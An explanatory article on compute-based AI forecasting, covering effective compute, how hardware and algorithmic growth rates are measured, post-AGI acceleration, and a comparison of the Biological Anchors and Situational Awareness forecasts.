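# Forecasting AI capability from hardware growth, algorithmic progress and acceleration after AGI

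## Hardware growth, algorithmic progress and effective compute

Compute-based forecasting uses growth in the resources that go into artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate when it will reach a given level of ability and how fast it will improve after that. Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations that adjust the numbers inside it until it performs its task well. The total number of these floating-point operations (FLOP) is the model's training compute. Models with more training compute tend to perform better, and the relationship is regular enough that researchers fit curves to it, called scaling laws.

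Algorithms matter too, because a better training method gets the same performance from fewer operations. Forecasters track the growth rates of both compute and algorithms, then work out how long AI will take to reach a milestone at those rates. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, though each forecaster defines it more narrowly. Many then add an acceleration term, reasoning that AI able to do AI research would speed up AI progress.

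### Chips and spending

Training compute is the money spent multiplied by the number of operations a dollar buys. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, link investment to performance with two functions. Hardware price performance, f_h, turns an investment i into a compute budget b = f_h(i). Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns that budget into performance p = f_a(b). Performance for a given investment is therefore p = f_a(f_h(i)), which rises over time because both functions improve.

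Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, which explains a factor of roughly 4. The remaining factor of about 50 comes from everything else, including better algorithms.

Most of the growth in compute for the largest models has come from increased spending. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, estimates that compute per dollar has improved about 1.5x a year over six decades, and that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5x a year over the last decade. Multiplied together, these rates give 3.75x a year, close to the 4x a year at which the compute used in the largest training runs has grown. The growth in investment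 is harder to sustain, because ten more years at 2.5x would mean spending almost 10,000 times as much as today.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency, S, is the amount of capability a unit of compute buys, relative to a base year. If a new method halves the compute needed for a fixed result, S doubles. Multiplying it by training compute C gives effective compute:

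E = C × S

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, gave an early definition and estimate of effective compute. They measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and found that by 2018 the best design needed 25 times less. Over the same six years, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. To explain this figure, they imagine scaling up the models of 2012, with more parameters, more data and some tuning but "nothing more clever than that", until they match the models of 2018. The rise in effective compute is how many times more compute this would take than the 2012 models used.

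On a graph of capability against training compute, an algorithmic improvement shifts the curve to the left. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* defines effective compute by the size of that shift. In the notation of Pilz and colleagues, this definition assumes that f_new(C) = f_old(S × C), so the improvement has the same effect as multiplying training compute by S. Pilz and colleagues' own model doesn't need this assumption, because it allows the curve f_a to change shape in any way as it improves.

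The assumption holds only approximately. Some advances help little until developers train at large scale. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives a 10 to 50x gain at large scale, while multi-query attention, a later refinement, gives no gain in training (about 1x). Where an advance helps only at large scale, S depends on C, and part of what looks like algorithmic progress would not have happened without bigger computers.

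The comparison also means little when the old algorithm is too weak. Hernandez and Brown suggest that DQN, an early method for learning to play games, might have needed at least 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo to play Go as well. Comparing against brute-force search gives astronomical factors. This is one reason they thought 25x was too low, since it leaves out everything that made AlexNet possible.

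Forecasters also differ over which improvements to count in S. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) multiplies 4.5x a year from compute by 3x from training algorithms to get over 10x. It then includes gains made after the main training run, by teaching models to use tools or to reason at length before answering. Anthropic informally estimates these gains at another 3x, which takes the total above 30x. Either value of S is usable if the distance to AGI includes the same kinds of gain. A forecaster who counts tool use in S but not in the distance will get a date that is too early.

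### The growth equation

Because effective compute is a product, the yearly growth factors of its components multiply and their logarithms add. Forecasters usually count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. A growth factor of 3x is 0.48 OOMs, and 4x is 0.60. Leopold Aschenbrenner popularized the phrase "counting the OOMs" in "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). In these units, Hernandez and Brown's estimate is 5.5 OOMs from compute plus 1.4 from algorithms, or 6.9 OOMs in six years.

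Genewein and colleagues do the same for the present. They take 1.5x from hardware, 2.5x from investment and 3x from algorithms, which multiply to 11.25x a year, or 0.18 + 0.40 + 0.48 = 1.05 OOMs (the parts are rounded). They round this down to 10x. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. They call the figure conservative and warn that the uncertainty in each factor compounds in the product. The total also depends heavily on how algorithmic progress is measured. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) explains that, for language models, the 3x figure is the yearly fall in the compute needed to predict the next word of a text equally well. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead holds ability on a combined scale of many tests constant, and finds that the compute needed falls about 6x a year. Using 6x instead of 3x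 would double Genewein and colleagues' total to 22.5x.

They also calculate that if investment stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still cut the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload at least 4x a year. At 4x a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This calculation covers the price of abilities AI already has. Forecasts of AGI need the trend for the most capable models, which also depends on spending.

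Write h for the growth of compute, chips and spending together, and a for the growth of algorithmic efficiency, both in OOMs a year. Until AGI arrives, at time T, effective compute follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log E(t) = log E₀ + (h + a)t

After AGI, AI does the algorithmic research and multiplies its pace by m, the acceleration term:

log E(t) = log E(T) + (h + m·a)(t − T)

The multiplier applies only to a because algorithmic research is done on computers, so AI can take it over at once, whereas factories and power stations take time to build.

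If compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows by h + a = 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 OOMs a year. If AGI needs 5 OOMs more effective compute than today's models, it arrives in 5 / 1.08 = 4.6 years. If algorithmic efficiency grows 6x a year instead, effective compute grows by 1.38 OOMs a year and the wait falls to 3.6 years. If the rate is 3x until AGI and algorithmic progress then speeds up by a factor of m = 5, growth rises to 0.60 + 5 × 0.48, or about 3 OOMs a year, and the next 5 OOMs take about 20 months.

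The arrival date in this model is the gap divided by h + a, so raising the acceleration term m from 5 to 50 does not change it. Acceleration affects the date only if it starts before AGI, while AI is doing part of the research. If AI tools made algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast from today on, the time to AGI would fall from 4.6 years to 3.8. When AGI arrives, as well as what follows it, therefore depends on how much AI already speeds up research.

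### What the equation leaves open

The equation gives a quantity of effective compute, which a forecaster must still convert into a statement of what a model can do. Genewein and colleagues leave this conversion open. When effective compute grows exponentially, ability does too if the two are proportional, but ability grows only linearly if each equal step takes ten times more effective compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* offers a linear conversion. On exams where the spread of human scores is known, GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. That suggests about one human standard deviation per OOM, with wide error bars. One pair of models is weak evidence for a forecast spanning several OOMs, though the post finds steps of similar size between later models in programming and mathematics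 contests.

Other forecasters use a single threshold instead of the scale, such as the compute a human brain uses. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) object that this approach assumes brain-sized compute leads to AGI, which nobody has demonstrated. The threshold also depends on the milestone chosen. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, while MacAskill and Moorhouse require the 90th percentile of skilled adults. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

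Forecasters must also decide how to set h and a. An exogenous model takes them as assumptions. Aschenbrenner, for example, estimates from past trends that compute and algorithms each contribute about 0.5 OOMs a year, and extends both trends. An endogenous model calculates growth from its causes, such as the money and researchers that firms put in. *GATE* (2025), an economic model by Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues, derives the path of effective compute from investment in chips, chip research and software research. Unlike the simple sum, it accounts for the fact that a better algorithm improves every chip already installed, while a better chip design helps only as firms buy new chips.

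The choice of model matters most when a trend breaks. Suppose compute growth drops from 4x to 2x a year, which halves h. In an exogenous model, a stays the same, total growth is 0.78 OOMs a year, and the 5-OOM gap takes 6.4 years to close. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead treats algorithmic progress as dependent on investment in compute, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. If a halves along with h, the same gap takes 9.3 years to close. It is hard to tell from past data which model is right, because compute has grown and algorithms have improved steadily over the same years.

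Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* treats the acceleration term m as a constant. Aschenbrenner argues that millions of automated researchers would speed up algorithmic progress about tenfold, from 0.5 OOMs a year to 5. With a constant m, the graph of log E is two straight lines that meet at AGI, so growth after AGI is still exponential, but faster.

In a feedback model, m changes as AI improves. Better algorithms make AI researchers more capable and cheaper to run, which leads to more research and may bend the line upwards. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme case, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. No physical quantity does this, and they expect frictions to bend the curve into an S well before then, but where the frictions set in is unknown. The line can also bend downwards,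 if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them. A model with a constant m rules out both outcomes by assumption.

### Scenarios and probability forecasts

Small changes in the inputs move the result by years, as the waiting times below show for compute growing at 4x a year.

| Gap to AGI | Algorithms at 3x a year | Algorithms at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 OOMs | 2.8 years | 2.2 years |
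| 5 OOMs | 4.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 7 OOMs | 6.5 years | 5.1 years |

A scenario describes how events unfold in one cell, including which models companies release, what those models can do and how governments respond. Sarma and colleagues classify *AI 2027*, a widely read April 2025 account of AI taking over AI research, as a scenario. A probability forecast assigns a probability to every cell. If all six are equally likely, there is an even chance of AGI within four years and a one-in-six chance that it takes more than six. In practice, forecasters use continuous ranges for every input, usually drawing values at random thousands of times and counting how many runs reach AGI by each year.

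A scenario and a median forecast can give different dates for AGI without contradicting each other. Delays have no upper limit, but the fastest possible route has a definite length, so the most likely single year for AGI often comes before the median, the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. An author can build a scenario around the earlier year and still report the later one as the median. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts much as defence planners use contingencies, choosing scenarios that are plausible and demanding even if they are unlikely. A scenario that is useful for planning may still get the date wrong, and readers need the probability distribution to judge how likely its path is.

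## How the two growth rates are measured

Forecasters can count training compute, at least in principle, but they have to infer algorithmic progress from the improvement that compute does not explain. Any error in the compute figures therefore carries over into the estimates of algorithmic progress.

### Growth in training compute

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, outsiders can estimate its training compute as about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). If the developer publishes neither figure, outsiders can instead multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that peak they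 achieve and the length of the run. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% of that peak for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For many recent models, outsiders have to guess several of these factors.

Epoch AI collects such estimates and fits a trend line to the largest runs. Heffernan reports in *The 2030 Compute Landscape* that Epoch's dashboard in February 2026 showed growth of about 5x a year since 2020 for leading language models. An earlier Epoch study found 4 to 5x a year since 2010. Epoch also splits the growth since 2018 into more chips per run (1.7x a year), longer runs (1.5x) and faster chips (1.4x). These multiply to 3.6x, less than the dashboard's 5x. The two calculations cover different models and periods, and the gap gives some idea of how uncertain the rate is.

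Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate, because a three-month run that became 1.5 times longer every year would take almost two years after five years of growth. Without the increase in run length, growth from more and faster chips is 2.4x a year. This is close to the 2.5x a year that Heffernan gives for growth in the performance of the leading AI supercomputers.

The supply of chips sets another limit. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). If the largest training runs grow 5x a year, the share of the world's chips they use, or the time they take, must rise by about half each year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen only about 2.5x a year since 2024,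 after a surge in 2023. If sales kept growing at that rate, growth in the total stock would eventually slow to 2.5x a year too.

In the growth equation, h is 0.70 OOMs a year if hardware grows 5x a year and 0.40 if it grows 2.5x. If algorithms improve 3x a year, closing a 5-OOM gap to AGI takes 4.2 years at the faster hardware rate and 5.7 at the slower one.

All estimates for recent models depend on what outsiders can infer, because the companies keep their training compute secret. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some had used far less, according to the Chinese news report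 *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* (IT之家, 2026).

An earlier correction of the same kind appeared in March 2025, when Willison (2025) posted a note relaying a message from Anthropic. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger.

These disclosures give an upper limit on some models' training compute, but not a growth rate. Claude's training compute could have risen several-fold between early 2025 and late 2026 while staying under 10²⁶. Anthropic may be unusual, since McCandlish believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Still, the disclosures show that a model's place at the frontier is a poor guide to the size of its training run.

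### Algorithmic progress as a residual

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to repeat an old result with new methods, as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet. They found that the compute needed to match its performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7x a year. For language models, researchers have mostly used statistics instead. They collect models of many sizes and dates, estimate how much of the improvement came from compute, and attribute the rest to algorithmic progress.

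*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that remains after accounting for labour and capital. That remainder includes the effects of anything the researcher left out or measured badly, as well as productivity itself.

The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They work with a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of a text. In simplified form, their equation is:

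loss = L₀ + A / (N·e^(pt))^α + B / (D·e^(qt))^β

No model's loss can fall below L₀, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model gets more parameters N and more training tokens D, at rates set by the exponents α and β. The variable t is the number of years since a base year. Each year, algorithmic progress multiplies the effective number of parameters by e^p and the effective number of tokens by e^q.

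After a year of algorithmic progress, a developer can reach the same loss with e^p times fewer parameters and e^q times fewer tokens. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(p+q). A fit to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 gives a factor of about 2.8 a year, so the compute needed halves every eight months. Over the whole period, it fell by a factor of about 22,000. The familiar figure of 3x a year comes from this yearly estimate, and it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

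### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A model's loss gives little direct information about which tasks it can do. Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are closer to what forecasters care about, but on most of them the best models get nearly everything right within a year or two. As a result, there may be no test that is informative about both a model from 2021 and one from 2025.

Epoch AI gets round this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, written with researchers at Google DeepMind, by linking tests through the models that took more than one of them. It gives each model a capability Q and each benchmark a difficulty H, and assumes:

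score = σ(w × (Q − H))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and w sets how steep the curve is for that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers find the values of Q, H and w that best reproduce 1,324 known scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fix both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1.

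On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch's public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses the same method but has different units and continuously updated data.

A single number misses some differences between models. For example, Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predict, and worse on one that involves images. Still, the method accounts for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The index also leans towards mathematics and reasoning, because the tests that go into it do.

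Epoch then estimates algorithmic progress from these scores in two steps, using the equation:

Q = k × ln C + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with compute when the algorithms stay the same, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, the researchers compare models within families that a developer trained with one recipe at several sizes, so differences within a family come from compute alone. The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models is 0.168. The researchers then use this k to calculate b for every other model and measure how fast b rises among the best ones.

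The result is 0.297 a year. With Q fixed in the equation, the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

Most of the uncertainty is in k. The estimate is 5x with the slope from the original Llama family, 4x with Llama 2's, and 20x with Llama 3.1's. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1x and 50x. Each family has only four models, and Epoch can't explain why Llama 3.1 differs so much from the others.

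The estimate of algorithmic progress also depends on the period chosen, because a single average can hide a large change in the rate. Epoch finds a possible break in the spring of 2024, when capability went from rising 0.35 units a year to rising 0.69. With k at 0.168 and compute growing 4.5x a year throughout, these slopes imply algorithmic gains of about 1.8x a year before the break and 13x a year after it. The break may not be real, since the same test found one in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But its timing fits the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

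### Catching up and moving the frontier

Forecasting AGI requires knowing the trend at the frontier, but much of the data measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to repeat an existing result.

Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because the follower knows that the result is possible and can often copy part of the method. The follower can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, which doesn't help to build a model better than any that exists. Epoch excludes distilled models from its estimate because much of the compute that went into them was used outside their final training run.

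One estimate from December 2025 put catch-up progress at 16x to 60x a year. The objection is that inefficient large models drive this result. Suppose the first model to reach some score uses 10²⁵ FLOP, although a more efficient design could have done so at the time with 2 × 10²⁴. A year later, another model reaches the same score with 4 × 10²³. The measured fall in compute is 25x, but the best available method has improved only 5x, and the remaining factor of 5 comes from the first model's inefficiency.

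A high catch-up rate can be useful for some purposes, such as predicting when a small company will be able to afford today's best abilities, but it is the wrong value for *a* in the growth equation. At 16x to 60x a year, with compute growing 4x a year, the 5-OOM gap would close in 2.1 to 2.8 years instead of 4.6.

Epoch's data allow a less extreme version of the same comparison. Tracking the most capable models gives a growth rate of 6x a year, while tracking the models with the highest b at each date, even if they aren't the most capable, gives 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x. The most efficient models aren't always the largest, so the second rate is also less informative about the frontier.

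### Gains that depend on scale

All of these statistical estimates assume that S is the same at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced the single multiplier with a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C / f(C) to match the old method with compute C.

They began by removing modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a total of 21.7x over an LSTM, the standard network for language before the transformer, but the measured total was only 7.9x. Including generous figures from other papers for improvements they had not tested (better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and designs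 that use only part of the network for each token) brings the total to about 76x. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated 22,000x for roughly the same period, which is nearly 300 times larger.

Then they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, from 7.9x at a fairly poor level of loss to 29x at a better one. The advantage grows this way when two methods improve with compute at different rates. If the loss above the floor falls as C^(−u) for the old method and as C^(−v) for the new one, with v larger than u, then f(C) grows in proportion to C^(1 − u/v).

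They extend the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, and get a 352x gain from the switch to transformers and 3.7x from the "Chinchilla" rule for balancing model size against data. Both gains grow with scale. Everything else contributes 2.6x. The factors multiply to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year, and the two scale-dependent gains account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

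This changes what the 3x figure means, because a developer who stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP throughout the period would have gained only about 20x from better algorithms. That is less than the 32x that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to ten years of better hardware.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. In a series of modern models that differ only in size, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2x relative to an ordinary transformer. The algorithm is the same throughout the series, so the apparent progress comes entirely from extra compute.

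Some of the growth counted in a therefore belongs in h. Gundlach and colleagues assume that compute grows 4.1x a year, so a gain of 63% a year means efficiency relative to an LSTM rises roughly as C^0.35. If that relationship held generally and compute grew 4x a year, scale alone would add 1.6x a year to measured efficiency. A measured gain of 3x a year would then fall to about 1.9x if compute stopped growing. These figures are illustrative, but the dependence on scale is one reason to expect a slowdown in compute growth to slow algorithmic progress as well.

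*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works through an extreme case in which capability = min(A, C) × C. Better algorithms (A) help only until A reaches the level of compute (C). Beyond that point, capability equals C², and all further growth comes from compute. A researcher who divides capability by compute would get C and would mistake its yearly growth for algorithmic progress.

The finding may not support a conclusion this strong, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation to 2023 covers a wide range of compute. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the result considerably, and few people have tried to optimize LSTMs at scale. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for success.

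Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found only negligible changes in the exponents α and β. Their evidence on this point is weaker than the experimental evidence, though, because their regression relies on the historical record, which contains few large LSTMs to compare with large transformers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also raises the possibility that researchers found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected to have more compute. If their compute had been fixed, they might have looked for and found improvements that work at the scale they had.

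Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that dependence on scale weakens the case for progress that accelerates through software alone, but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, against recent methods. Compute grows little in that time, so these comparisons include little of the spurious gain that builds up against a ten-year-old baseline. Companies have not published the data needed to check this.

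### Why the split is hard to identify

Estimates of the yearly fall in compute needed for a fixed result now run from about 2x to 60x.

| Source | What stays fixed | Data | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, compared with an LSTM | Small training runs, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1x |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss | Hundreds of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8x |
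| Epoch AI, most capable models | Capability score | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| Epoch AI, most efficient models | Capability score | The same | 9x (3x to 40x) |
| Catch-up estimate, December 2025 | A capability already reached | Later models that match earlier ones | 16x to 60x |

Some of this spread comes from measuring different things. Much of the rest comes from the fact that compute and algorithms improved together. In Epoch's equation, capability rises by 0.55 units a year, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^(0.55/k) a year. Dividing by the growth of training compute leaves the algorithmic part. Take 4.5x for compute:

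| k | Growth in effective compute | Algorithmic part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 98x | 22x |
| 0.168 | 26x | 6x |
| 0.20 | 16x | 3.5x |

All three rows fit the frontier trend equally well, so the choice between them depends on the twelve Llama models. The historical data could be used to distinguish the rows if either compute or algorithms had stayed flat for a few years while the other improved.

A related bias arises when the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, because a regression may attribute the effect of one to the other. Gundlach and colleagues cite Parker Whitfill's calculation that correcting for this could cut the 22,000x estimate from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues by about a factor of ten, which would lower the yearly rate to roughly 2.2x.

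Errors in the compute figures shift the split in the same way. If outsiders' estimates were right in 2023 but five times too high in 2026, compute would have grown 2.6x a year instead of 4.5x, and with k at 0.168 the algorithmic part would rise from 6x to 10x. If outsiders overestimated every model by the same factor, the growth rate would be unaffected.

The sum h + a stays the same, so the forecast date of AGI doesn't change as long as both trends continue. But m multiplies only a, so with m = 5, growth after AGI would be 5.4 OOMs a year instead of 4.5. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Little of that compute is included in the size of a single pretraining run.

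Reinforcement learning causes the largest disagreement about what to count. Pretraining loss doesn't register it at all. Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's own version of the ECI, known as the AECI, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
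| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measures loss on its own data, so the Claude and OpenAI losses aren't comparable. Even within each company, scores don't depend on loss alone. The scores of three Claude models with the same loss span 10.5 points, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3.

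The AECI draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public index, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. For these four OpenAI models, though, the AECI agrees closely with the scale in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, at about 30 AECI points per unit. o3 scores 0.74 units higher than GPT-4o on the paper's scale. With k at 0.168, the same improvement would require about 80 times more pretraining compute. The loss barely changed between the two models.

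The same problem affects longer comparisons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to fall again in 2026. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from reasoning. He is probably right about capability, but pretraining algorithms may still have improved. A newer model may have reached the same loss with much less compute, and OpenAI hasn't published how much it used.

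Loss also has problems as a measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, notes that nobody knows how low it can go. Near that limit, a small fall in loss may come with a large gain in ability. Kaplan adds that developers can change pretraining in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the finished model.

Researchers who attribute the whole gain from reasoning to S will get a higher rate of algorithmic progress than those who add the compute used for reinforcement learning to C, because the second method attributes part of the gain to using more compute. Similarly, if a company uses a large model to write better training text for a smaller one, the smaller model looks very efficient unless researchers also count the compute used to write the text.

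## Biological Anchors and Situational Awareness, two forecasts with fixed growth rates

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020), usually called Bio Anchors, estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The foundation Open Philanthropy had asked Cotra when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Her median estimate was the early 2050s. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

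Both forecasts use exogenous growth rates, and the choice of rates accounts for most of the roughly 26-year gap between their dates.

### The anchors

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises the idea as treating compute as the main bottleneck, which turns a question about TAI into a question about FLOP. In 2020 nobody knew how much compute TAI would need, so Cotra used quantities from biology as guesses and gave each one a probability.

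| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to years | 15% |
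| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation done by all animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that all six are too low.

The lifetime and evolution anchors are direct counts of computation. If a brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. Training GPT-3 had already taken about 3 × 10²³ FLOP by 2020, so the lifetime anchor is close to a lower bound. The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹, which is 17 orders of magnitude higher.

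The three neural-network anchors carry most of the weight. They start from a model that takes about as much compute to run as a brain does, and calculate its training compute as:

C = F × H × D

F is the compute needed to run the model for one second, and D is the number of examples it must train on, which Cotra estimated from scaling trends in machine learning. H is the horizon, the number of seconds the model must act for before anyone can score the result. The horizon is very short for predicting the next word, but may be years for a business strategy. A horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times as much training compute.

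### When the compute becomes affordable

Let R be the compute that TAI would need with the algorithms of 2020. Developers can afford it once

spending × FLOP per dollar × S ≥ R

where S is algorithmic efficiency relative to 2020. Cotra assumed that:

- The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The cost doubles every two years (1.4x a year) until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, in the early 2040s, and then grows 3% a year along with GDP.
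- A dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and twice as much every 2.5 years (1.3x a year).
- Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, depending on the anchor. That is about 1.3x a year.

R is a probability distribution, so the date is too. The chance of TAI by a given year is the chance that R is no larger than the effective compute developers can afford by then. For 2053, these assumptions give a budget of about $560 billion at 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar, which buys 5 × 10³² FLOP. Algorithms are about 5,800 times as efficient as in 2020, so effective compute is about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. In this simplified version of the model, a median date of 2053 means that R has a 50% chance of being below 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP.

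Nothing in the model lets AI speed up research. Davidson's 2023 extension, which added that feedback, moved the median only from 2053 to 2043.

### How wrong each growth rate was

In February 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He took measured growth rates from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, which relies on Epoch AI data. Effective compute had grown 10.7x a year, the product of about 3.6x from training compute and 3.0x from algorithms. Cotra's three rates multiply to only 2.4x a year.

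The 3.6x figure matches the product of Epoch's figures for more chips, longer runs and faster chips. Comparing these with Cotra's assumptions shows how much each assumption contributed to the error.

The growth rates in Biological Anchors add up to 0.37 OOMs a year, so reaching TAI in 33 years implies a gap of 12.3 OOMs in 2020. The measured rates add up to 1.03 OOMs a year, which would close the same gap in 12 years. The last column below changes one rate and keeps the others from Biological Anchors.

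| Input | Assumed | Measured | Share of the shortfall in OOMs a year | Date if only this rate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 1.4x | 1.7x | 13% | 2047 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3x | 1.4x | 5% | 2050 |
| Length of training runs | 1.0x | 1.5x | 27% | 2042 |
| Algorithms | 1.3x | 3.0x | 55% | 2037 |
| All four | 2.4x | 10.7x | 100% | 2032 |

If the 21-year error between 2053 and 2032 is divided in proportion to these shares, algorithms account for 11 to 12 years, longer training runs for five to six, spending for about three and chip prices for one.

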